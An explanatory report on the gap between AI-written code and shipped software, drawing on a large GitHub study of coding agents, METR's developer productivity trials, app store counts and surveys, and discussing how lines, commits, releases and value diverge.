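# Why more AI-written code has not meant proportionally more software shipped

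## How does written code become shipped software?

AI coding tools use large language models to write and change software on a developer's instructions. The early ones, which spread from 2022, finished the line a developer was typing. Today's coding agents take a description of a task, edit the files, run the result and return a finished change. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, who estimated in May to July 2026 that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright. The figure is rough because JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, asked for ranges and averaged the midpoints, and its three categories (agent-written, AI-assisted and manual) add up to 112%.

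The amount of finished software has not grown in proportion to the amount of code written. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They estimate that starting to use an interactive AI agent, which works under the developer's supervision, raised the lines of code a developer wrote by 741% but the number of releases, or numbered versions sent to users, by only 20%. So most of the extra code was held up before it reached users, went into bigger releases, or was not the kind that leads to a release. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what happens to code after someone writes it.

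### From a request to a release

Suppose customers of an invoicing program want a small feature, a button that exports their invoices as a spreadsheet. Someone at the company writes up the request as an issue, or ticket, in a shared tracker, where colleagues decide what the button should do, including which columns and date format to use and whether a clerk may export invoices that only a manager can open. This step, called specification, consists mostly of people making decisions.

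A developer then takes the ticket and opens a branch, a separate version of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. The developer writes code there and occasionally saves a set of related changes as a commit, with a short description. Anyone can reverse a commit later. When the button seems to work, the developer opens a pull request, which proposes adding the branch to the main code.

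The pull request usually sets off automated tests. A server builds the whole program and checks, for example, that old invoices still open. The tests catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. Another developer then reviews the code and approves the changes, asks for corrections or turns them down. After approval, somebody merges the branch into the main code. Before the button can reach customers, the company has to package the main code as a release, with a version number and a list of changes, and decide when it goes out. Customers will then use the button only if they notice it and want it.

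In practice, work often returns to an earlier stage. A failed test sends it back to coding, and a reviewer's question about the clerk's permissions can send it back as far as specification.

When an agent writes the code, much of the checking moves to the developer who assigned the task. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% of developers compared an agent's output with the requirements and 56% inspected the changes themselves. Only 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

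### Three generations of tools

**Autocomplete** suggests code as the developer types. GitHub Copilot, which launched in June 2022, was the first such tool based on a language model to be widely used. Autocomplete speeds up only the writing of code. Before that code ships, people still have to commit it, open pull requests, review it and release it the same way they did before.

**Interactive agents** arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent explores the existing code, edits several files, runs tests and revises its work while the developer watches and approves. Cursor and Claude Code are examples. Demirer and colleagues call these tools "sync agents" and classify them as producing lines and files under supervision, but only helping with commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising changes.

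**Autonomous agents** followed within months. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced one that developers can assign a ticket to. It starts its own machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests, opens a draft pull request with its commits, and notifies the developer. OpenAI's Codex offered a similar service the same month. Such an agent handles every step from the first line of code to the pull request, but a person still has to merge the result. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article on the same research, adds that these agents by design cannot release software directly.

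*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) places a generation of chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, between autocomplete and agents, in 2023 and 2024. Demirer and colleagues leave chat out because people use it on many platforms and for many purposes besides code. They also acknowledge that the distinction between the two kinds of agent has blurred, because Claude Code and Codex can work as either, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it.

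At the end of 2026, an agent can take a feature like the export button from a written description to a tested pull request without supervision. People also use agents before and after coding. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) used them to draft and validate requirements documents, build whole features, debug, and catch up on a codebase after leave. Ryan Salva of Google, who previously led the team developing Copilot, told Communications of the ACM that the newest agents take on large-scale tasks such as code review.

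Developers vary widely in how much they use coding agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues, based on more than 120,000 software projects, that between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. In the JetBrains survey, about 22% of developers let agents write more than four-fifths of their code. These figures measure adoption, so they don't show the limits of what agents can do.

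### What people count, and what the counts miss

Each stage leaves a trace that researchers and managers can count.

| Count | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text that developers or tools add or change | Whether the text does anything useful |
| Files touched | How widely a change spreads | How hard the change was |
| Commits | Saved bundles of changes | Size: the same work can make two commits or twenty |
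| Pull requests | Changes that developers offer for review | Whether anyone accepted them, unless the count covers merged ones only |
| Resolved tickets | Requests that a team has marked as done | Whether the request mattered, and how finely the team split its work |
| Releases | New numbered versions | What is in them, and online services that update without version numbers |
| Downloads and ratings | Some contact with users | Whether people keep using the program |

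Lines of code are the least reliable of these measures, because one generated file or copied library can outweigh months of editing. In the GitHub data, developers who took up autocomplete had been changing an average of about 42,000 lines a week beforehand, but the median developer changed only about 2,200. Demirer and colleagues use commits as their main measure of coding activity and compare each developer with that developer's own earlier output, which keeps a few very large accounts from dominating the result.

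The problem with releases, by contrast, is that they are rare. Most developers make none in a given week, and a percentage change can't be calculated from a starting level of zero. The release estimate for autocomplete is therefore based on about 3,500 of the roughly 14,000 developers in the commit estimate.

Counting completed tickets comes closer to measuring what a company wants, but it also rewards volume. A Microsoft developer surveyed for *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recalled early workweeks that were about "completing as many ADO items as possible" (ADO is Microsoft's ticket system). The developer said real growth as an engineer came from setting aside blocks of hours to study one topic in depth.

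The GitHub data cover only the main branches of public projects, so they would miss a privately developed commercial program. Some useful code is also never meant for release. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a 2026 case study of what engineers get for their spending on AI, found that prototypes and experiments accounted for 23% of the agent use that respondents described, internal tools for 20%, and documents and reports for 11%. A prototype can help a team reject a bad idea while adding many lines of code and no release. A flat release count is not evidence of a blockage when the code was never meant to be released.

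Researchers have long known that activity is only one part of productivity. The usual framework, SPACE, also includes satisfaction, performance, communication and efficiency. Yet Farrag cites a review of 39 studies of AI and developer productivity in which only 15% of the studies examined more than three of these five dimensions.

### Throughput and waiting time

Throughput is the number of items a team finishes per day or week. Waiting time is how long an item sits before somebody deals with it. Either can change without the other changing.

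Suppose the invoicing team's reviewers get through ten pull requests a day and thirty are open, so a new one waits three days. Agents then raise the number developers open each day from ten to fifteen. The developers have every reason to feel faster, but the reviewers still finish ten a day, so throughput doesn't change and customers get nothing extra. The queue grows by five a day, and after six working days sixty pull requests are open and a new one waits six days.

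A team can also finish more per day even when individual tasks take longer. An autonomous agent may need an hour for a task that its owner could have done in forty minutes, but the team still gains if the owner spends that hour on other work. An experiment that times single tasks can therefore disagree with a count of merged pull requests even when both are accurate.

### How much of the working week goes into writing code

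Surveys that ask developers to divide their week among a long list of activities put writing code at roughly 11% to 20%.

The lowest figure in that range comes from Kumar and colleagues, who surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024. Coding new features took about 11% of the week, slightly less than communication and meetings (12%). Debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. The survey counted debugging, refactoring and writing tests separately, which lowers the coding figure. Only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey, which took place during a security drive at Microsoft. *The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2026) gives 14%, but it appears to draw on the same survey, so it probably isn't an independent measurement.

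*Today was a Good Day*, an older Microsoft study by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, gathered 5,971 responses. *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021), reproduces its figure for the share of time spent coding, but gives it as 15% in the text and 17% in a table. Russo and colleagues also asked 192 professionals, mostly outside Microsoft, about the same fifteen activities in spring 2020. Coding took 18% of their time, then 20% two weeks later. The spread between individuals was about as large as the average, so these figures combine people who barely code with people who do little else.

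The much higher figures in circulation mostly measure something broader. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a field study by Xia and colleagues in which 78 developers spent about 58% of 3,148 working hours understanding existing code. Developers do that kind of reading while coding, debugging and reviewing, so the 58% doesn't contradict the 11%.

All of these numbers predate the wide use of agents, and the share of time spent writing code has probably fallen since. In a survey reported in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), 82% of engineers said by April 2025 that they spent less time writing code with an assistant, and their work had shifted towards checking. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found a similar shift in a trial of early-2025 tools, using screen recordings to label what developers did on 74 tasks. *Measuring the Impact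 of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing output, waiting and sitting idle.

If writing code takes 15% of the week, a tool that made it instantaneous would free only that 15%, as Amdahl's law implies. Agents can free more time by also taking over debugging, tests and documentation, but they add code to review. Code review took about 5% of the week in all three surveys. If developers wrote 741% more lines and colleagues reviewed every line at the old pace, review would take 42% of the week.

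## How much more code, and how much more software, do developers on GitHub produce?

The 741% and 20% figures come from a study that tracked code through six stages, from lines written to releases. Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's own data on who was using Copilot, then checked four software marketplaces for new programs and signs that people used them. The study was observational, and developers chose when to start using AI, so the estimates depend heavily on whom the researchers compared them with.

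### Why the comparison group comes from the year before

Demirer and colleagues first determined when each developer adopted a tool. For autocomplete, they used Copilot subscriptions from the second half of 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. For Claude Code, they used a developer's first change to a CLAUDE.md file, which the tool reads at the start of a session. For autonomous agents, they used the traces that agents leave on the pull requests they open.

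Developers tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. To account for this, the researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had never adopted any of the tools. That developer had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier (for some tools, in the same week) and had made a similar number of commits in the eleven weeks before that. The researchers followed both developers for 30 weeks and compared each one's output with their own earlier average.

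A comparison group from the same year would have caused two problems. By 2025, many developers with no public trace of AI use were probably using it privately, which would make the measured effect too small. Developers who had avoided AI may have been less active in general, which would make it too large. Using a 2024 group avoids both problems and still matches holidays and academic terms. However, anything else that sped up work on GitHub during 2025, but not during 2024, counts as an effect of AI. The 2024 group may also have had autocomplete and chat assistants, so the estimates for agents don't compare using AI with using none.

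### From lines to releases

The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents (their own output) | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
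| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects touched | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no separate estimate | 1.3 times |

With all three generations of tools, commits rose by about 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by about 50%, and releases by about 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the progressively smaller increases with a production model in which human work at the later stages limits output. Autonomous agents depart from this pattern at the pull request stage, because they open pull requests themselves.

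The last column is less reliable than the others because it simply adds the three effects, which come from different people in different years. Nobody observed a group of developers going from no AI to all three tools and shipping 30% more.

The two kinds of agent are also hard to separate in these data, because most people who take up an autonomous agent increase their use of interactive ones too, roughly fivefold in Microsoft's records. The researchers therefore counted those developers' commits inside an agent's pull request towards autonomous agents, and the rest of their output towards interactive ones. Adopters of autonomous agents make up about four-fifths of the sample behind the 741%. Releases belong to whole projects, so nobody can split them this way, and the 20% already includes whatever autonomous agents contributed to those projects.

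Press coverage has mostly attributed the 741% to the right kind of tool. Quartz (2026) and Kim, writing for IT Brew, both credited it to tools that work alongside the developer, though Quartz confused commits with pull requests by describing them as code submitted for review. *AI Coding Tools Write 180% More Code*, a blog post by the software vendor nocode.tech, made a bigger mistake by crediting the whole 17.3-fold increase in lines to autonomous agents.

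### Could a busy spell explain the rise?

Before adoption, the adopters and their matches followed parallel trends at every stage, which supports comparing them. To see what a busy spell looks like without AI, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other tools: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Commits spiked after developers adopted either tool, but most of the increase faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, commits were up 14% for GitHub Pro, which is within the margin of error of zero, and 23% for Docker. Even if all of Docker's 23% came from a busy spell, interactive agents would still have raised commits by 86%.

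The same test weakens the estimates for the other stages much more. Docker users changed 183% more lines and had 12% more releases. Subtracting those figures leaves interactive agents with 559% more lines and 8% more releases, and the 8% isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The subtraction probably removes too much, because Docker makes software easier to ship and may well raise releases itself, and some of the people who took it up in 2025 were probably also using AI agents. Still, the evidence is strong for a large rise in commits but fairly weak for any rise in releases. If the true effect on releases is smaller than 20%, the gap between code and software is wider than in the headline figures.

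Field experiments by Cui and colleagues on the same autocomplete tool in the same period found a productivity gain of about 26%, not far from the 36% estimated here.

Demirer and colleagues also looked separately at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their commits fell and levelled off while Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the leading models behind the tool, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, 2025. There was no later rise among comparable early adopters of autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change. Better models explain the later rise in Claude Code's effect more easily than practice does, and a busy spell from the spring doesn't explain it.

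### Whose output rose?

The 741% figure is the average of each developer's own percentage increase, so it doesn't mean that the developers as a group wrote eight times as much code. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average increase is 55%, but together they produce only 13% more commits.

This matters because the least active developers had by far the largest percentage gains. Demirer and colleagues also estimated the effect of interactive agents separately for each tenth of the sample, ranked by earlier output at the stage in question:

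| Stage | Least active tenth | Fifth tenth | Most active tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +13,109% | +220% | −3% |
| Commits | +1,285% | +91% | +12% |
| Pull requests opened | +262% | +86% | +9% |
| Releases | +59% | +35% | −1% |

For developers in the middle of the distribution, code still increases more than releases, but the gap is far smaller than 741% versus 20%. The most active developers produce hardly any extra code, so there is little that could fail to reach a release. Because they write a large share of all public code, the effect on total output should be much smaller than the averages suggest.

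The last column could miss large gains among the biggest producers, because the researchers capped extreme changes before estimating. Their other method, which averages individual percentages, gives a 62% rise in commits for the most active quarter of developers. Together, the results suggest that percentage gains shrink a lot as baseline activity rises, so no single figure describes everyone, but they don't show that agents do nothing for prolific developers.

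The estimated 20% increase in releases is an average, and the estimates for individual tools vary widely. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters and 38% among adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, but by only about 1% among users of Copilot's interactive agent. They didn't rise at all among Codex users, even though those users' own commits rose by 94%. Different kinds of people chose different tools, so these figures can't be used to rank the tools.

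### What the release count leaves out

The release estimates cover only developers whose projects had released something in the eleven weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero can't be calculated. These developers account for about 12% of the adoptions behind the interactive-agent estimates. The release estimates therefore leave out anyone who shipped a first program thanks to AI.

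The release count is also an imperfect measure of how much a developer ships. For each week, the researchers counted how many of the projects a developer had committed to in the past twelve weeks issued a release, whoever issued it. If one member of a ten-person project takes up Claude Code, the project's release schedule may barely change, however much that person writes. The count can also overstate a developer's output, because someone who starts contributing to more projects gets credit for more releases even if none of those projects ships more often. Interactive agents raised the number of projects touched by 26%, so this could account for much of the 20%.

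Each release may also contain more than it used to, since many projects publish on a fixed schedule and include whatever is ready. The averages, taken at face value, imply that each release after adoption contained about seven times as many changed lines as before and about 1.4 times as many pull requests. Lines are a poor guide because AI tends to write wordier code. Pull requests are better, since each one is supposed to be a coherent change. If developers merged the same share of them as before and the changes were as useful, the amount of new material reaching users would have grown by closer to 65% than 20%. This is a guess, because nobody has measured what was in the releases. Even 65% growth would leave most of the increase in lines unexplained.

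The figure could also be low because it was measured too early. The effect on releases grew gradually after adoption, which makes sense if code takes months to ship, and it may still have been rising at week 30.

Using GitHub's internal records for November 2025, Demirer and colleagues also found that their public method picked up only 24% of the people using autonomous agents, because the rest used them solely on private projects. Among the people it did pick up, 73% of agent use was public. The researchers take the 73% figure as reassurance that they are seeing most of what these developers do. That seems fair, but the figure doesn't cover the other three-quarters of users, many of whom presumably write commercial software for employers.

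Finally, the estimates are already old for such a fast-changing technology. The researchers recorded adoptions up to late December 2025 and analysed output up to early February 2026. Only developers who started by about early September could reach week 21 of use by then. The figures in the tables therefore describe people who adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025 and had access to Opus 4.5 only near the end of the study period.

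### GitHub as a whole

Totals for the whole site avoid the problem of averaging percentages, and some of them are more recent. Demirer and colleagues found that merged pull requests and new public projects both grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then began growing faster in early 2025. Merged pull requests accelerated more than new projects, which fits the narrowing they found among individual developers. By early 2026, more than 5% of all public commits listed Claude Code as an author.

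Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, report that developers pushed code to GitHub 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth had previously averaged 15% a year. New public projects rose 67% over the preceding twelve months. In September 2026 they counted 16.5 million public commits that credited an AI tool, almost 20 times as many as in September 2025. The count misses AI-assisted commits with no credit line and may include copies of the same commit.

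An 80% increase is large but far less than eightfold. Some of it must come from new people rather than higher output per person, because GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts that quarter, compared with a quarterly average of 5.9 million in 2023 and 2024.

Package registries, where programmers publish reusable components for others to install, provide a closer measure of finished software. On PyPI, the main registry for Python, yearly growth in new packages fell from 26% before ChatGPT to 1% in the two years after it, then returned to near its old rate, at 23%, once coding agents arrived in February 2025. On crates.io, the registry for Rust, the figures for the same periods were 39%, 19% and 123%. Growth on both registries still picked up when Malo and colleagues removed some short-lived entries, for example by counting only Rust packages with more than one published version. The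 timing fits the arrival of agents reasonably well, though spam and changes in the registries' rules could have contributed.

The Craft suite, a project from autumn 2026, illustrates how much code a project can now produce before its software is finished. It is an attempt to recreate Photoshop, Word, Excel, AutoCAD and eight other commercial programs as free software. Malo and colleagues found that it reached 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days of public development, with an AI tool credited on at least 61% of its commits. It has published releases, and people have downloaded its files more than four million times, although automatic updates account for some of that. By the project's own assessment, nine of the twelve programs are at the alpha stage, three are at an earlier stage, and the median program is 50% ready for real work. Counting releases would make the project look very successful,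 even though someone who needs to edit a contract would probably still use Word.

### New apps and their users

App store data cover one gap in the GitHub estimates because they count new products, including those made by people who had never released anything. Demirer and colleagues bought weekly snapshots of Apple's and Google's app stores and daily snapshots of the Chrome extension store. They also collected data from SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

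New iPhone and iPad apps numbered about 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, though that rise began in 2024, before agents. New apps on Google Play stopped a long decline at about 42,000 a month in January 2025 and have since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge showed no change.

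Commercial trackers agree that new apps on Apple's App Store are increasing but disagree on by how much. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) counted 448,000 new apps in 2024 and 557,000 in 2025. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (2026) cited Sensor Tower figures of nearly 600,000 in 2025 and 235,800 in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Appfigures estimated growth of 60% for the same quarter, according to MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026), which advised treating such data with great caution. By Sensor Tower's count, new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, and the 2025 total was still about a third below the 2016 level.

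Total use of new apps hasn't grown. Demirer and colleagues added up the use of each month's new apps over their first three months, counting downloads for Android and ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads. Both totals were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024. The total for Chrome extensions fell, continuing an earlier decline. Meanwhile, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

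Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit, even through a better fit with individual tastes. That seems too strong, because the number of apps that find an audience can rise even as their share falls. If Apple's monthly total went from 45,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that found a small audience rose from about 9,500 to 11,200. On those rough figures, only about one in twenty of the extra apps found an audience, but ten ratings is a crude threshold for whether an app is useful to the people who have it.

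One possible reason so few caught on is that most of the extra apps aren't very good. When an app takes almost no effort to make, people will publish ideas they wouldn't have spent three months on before, and many won't stay to fix bugs or respond to users. TechSpot (2026) reported that people with little or no coding experience are driving the surge.

The other possibility is that good apps go unnoticed. Users find apps through search rankings, recommendations and friends, and none of these expands because there are more apps. TechSpot reported that total App Store downloads grew just 3% in 2025 and 2% so far in 2026. With demand growing so slowly, even excellent new apps would have had to take users from existing ones, and three months isn't long to do that.

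Demirer and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations. They got similar results with windows other than three months, which counts a little against slow discovery, but agents are too new for any window to be very long. Low quality probably explains much of the growth in apps with almost no ratings, given who is making them. It is a weaker explanation for the flat total, which limited demand alone could produce. Figures on how many people keep an app after trying it would help more than counts of ratings or downloads, because if users soon delete the new apps they find, discovery isn't the main problem.

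### Software that people build for themselves

Some of the missing software may be in use but never released. A team that asks an agent for a tool to reconcile its own spreadsheets has no reason to put it in an app store or on public GitHub, so the tool could save hours every week without appearing in any of the data above.

Surveys suggest that developers build plenty of software for in-house use. In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 13,338 respondents described the software they build in-house. According to Malo and colleagues, 77% wrote small scripts, 63% made internal tools for their team, and only 19% said they were replacing a paid product. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one program or added feature because coding agents would let it build its own.

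The product team at Lucid, a software company, for example, looked at commercial tools for researching customer accounts and then built its own, Archie, around the company's data. In its account of the project, Lucid also mentions usage costs, code review, security work and uncertainty about who would maintain the tool. Developers of software for private use don't have to find customers, but they still have to do most of the other work that comes after coding.

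None of these figures measures how much private software AI has added. The surveys don't cover whether the tools work or whether anyone still uses them, and people were writing small scripts for themselves long before agents. A company also counts toward McKinsey's 32% if it decided just once not to buy something, perhaps a minor feature.

The national accounts also don't show whether firms are building more software for themselves. Malo and colleagues report that in-house software's share of US software investment fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software's share rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. This decline doesn't rule out a boom in such tools, because statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay the developers who write it. If the same developers build twice as many tools for the same salaries, measured investment doesn't change.

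## How much of the extra code is a real gain?

If people are using a lot of software that nobody releases, the gap between code and finished software is smaller than it looks. The gap could also look too large because counts of code overstate how much useful work developers do. If an agent needs 300 lines for a feature that a developer used to write in 100, the number of lines triples but there is nothing extra to ship, even if review and testing go smoothly.

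One way to estimate the real gain is to measure time or value instead of the amount of code. Most of the direct evidence comes from METR, which has tried several methods since early 2025.

### Timing tasks with and without AI

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one. The developers described the tasks before the coin flip, so producing longer code or splitting the work into more pull requests couldn't make AI look better. METR compared how long the tasks took with and without AI, including the time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

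*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

This result is now dated. The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, fewer than half had used Cursor before, and they already knew their large codebases extremely well. But it still shows that line counts can be badly misleading, because the developers were slower with AI even though they wrote more code. METR researcher Kwa (2026) later found that they had added more lines on the tasks where they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many.

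METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved either group any time.

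The researchers don't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One told METR (2026) that they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that stood to gain the most from AI, and METR thinks the true savings are probably larger than its estimates.

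The refusals are some evidence that AI had become very useful, but they don't prove it, because the developers in the first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

METR's newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers a single task and had no group without AI, so it can't measure the total benefit of AI. But writing more code doesn't by itself make a script run faster, so wordiness can't explain this gain. The result also suggests that we can learn little about current tools from the 2025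 trials.

### Time saved and value gained

In January 2026, METR's Amy Deng tried to estimate time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. Deng collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work by hand. Deng divided that estimate by the time the staff had spent, counting each ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time-savings factor ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. The person with the highest factor typically had more than two agents working at once, while the others mostly ran one at a time.

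Deng treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the staff's productivity gain. They cover only work done with Claude Code, so someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done that day. The language model also usually overestimated times when Deng checked it against 34 human estimates, though on average it came within a factor of two or three.

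The other reason is that some of the work wouldn't have been done without AI. If AI saves twenty hours on a task that nobody would have done by hand, the gain is worth much less than twenty hours. Deng checked eight pull requests from one staff member and found that 3.5 of them, about 47% of the estimated hand-coding time, were work of this kind.

METR (2026), in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, illustrates the difference between speed and value with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. A document always takes an hour. A pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. If the engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly, AI raises the day's output from four documents and 0.8 pull requests to four documents and four pull requests. There are several ways to describe the gain:

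| Measure | Gain |
|---|---|
| Pull requests written | 5 times |
| Time the new day's work would take by hand, compared with the time it takes now | 3 times |
| Value, if documents and pull requests are each worth more alongside the other | 2.2 times |
| Time the old day's work took by hand, compared with the time it would take now | 1.7 times |

The value figure assumes a particular formula, the square root of documents times pull requests, but the order of the figures holds more generally. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models people who divide their time to get the most value. In that model, the gain in value is at least the time saving on old tasks and at most the time saving on new ones. Counting the engineer's pull requests overstates the gain in value by more than a factor of two, even though none of them is padded or pointless.

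Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians on three differently worded questions about value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR also asked one of the value questions about March 2025 and March 2027. The median was 1.3 times for 2025, and the median forecast for 2027 was 2.5 times.

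These numbers may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The figure of 1.3 times for March 2025 is also doubtful, because METR's trial measured a slowdown at that time, although in different people.

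The difference between the answers on speed and value is probably more reliable than either answer, because the same optimism should affect both.

### Wordier code

Suppose a developer would write a ten-line function to add the export button to the invoice program. An agent might split that function into four, with a comment above each, and use thirty lines to give customers the same button.

The 1.83 figure for METR's first trial comes from only ten developers, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy". Some of the extra lines, such as additional tests, may have been useful.

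Other studies disagree about whether AI code is wordy. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-generated files had more comments but fewer duplicated lines (14%, against 28% in human-written files). *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-generated code had roughly half as many lines as human code, probably because it left out things like error handling and unusual cases. If so, the code was shorter because it did less, like an export button that fails on an invoice with no date. METR's data are better suited to this question because the developers defined the tasks in advance, but the dataset is old and small.

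Kwa points out that once AI writes almost all the code, further growth in lines has to come mostly from something other than wordiness, unless people stop reading the code and let it get more bloated.

*SWE-chat* (2026) found that only 59.4% of the code agents produced ended up in users' commits, so a company that counts every line its agents generate will overstate how much it keeps. The GitHub estimates avoid this problem because they count only committed code.

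### Cheap tasks and easy tasks

When a task takes little enough effort, people do it even if it isn't very useful. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

The extra code has some value. If a sensible person chooses to spend an hour with an agent on something that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the result should be worth at least an hour of their ordinary work. But it could be worth only that hour, a twenty-fifth of the time it would have taken by hand. People also sometimes choose badly or build things for fun, and then even this minimum doesn't hold.

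Developers can also shift towards useful work that AI does well. A developer might spend half of a five-day week adding features, at one a day, and the other half tracking down crashes. Suppose an agent doubles the speed of feature work but doesn't help with the crashes. If the developer now spends four days on features, output rises from 2.5 features a week to eight, more than three times as many, while time spent on crashes falls by 60%. The shift may be sensible, but a count of features doesn't reflect the reduced work on crashes. Some participants in METR's second trial said they had changed the kinds of tasks they took on in this way.

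Some evidence suggests that the extra code shouldn't be dismissed as junk. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, AI agents differed more from one another than from humans. But code can do well on these measures even if nobody needed it.

### How much work is in OpenAI's Codex?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tried to measure the effort behind merged code rather than its length. It studied 41 core contributors to the public Codex repository. For each merged pull request, three language models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch told the models to judge the change's difficulty, not just its size. It then took the median estimate and divided those hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had made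 the commits.

| Quarter | Days with merged work | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column's evidence of a real gain depends heavily on the models' estimates. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, but if the estimates are double what they should be, a day counted as 24 hours contains only 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could do without AI. Someone who works on a change for three days and commits it all on the third will also appear to have done all the work that day, with or without AI.

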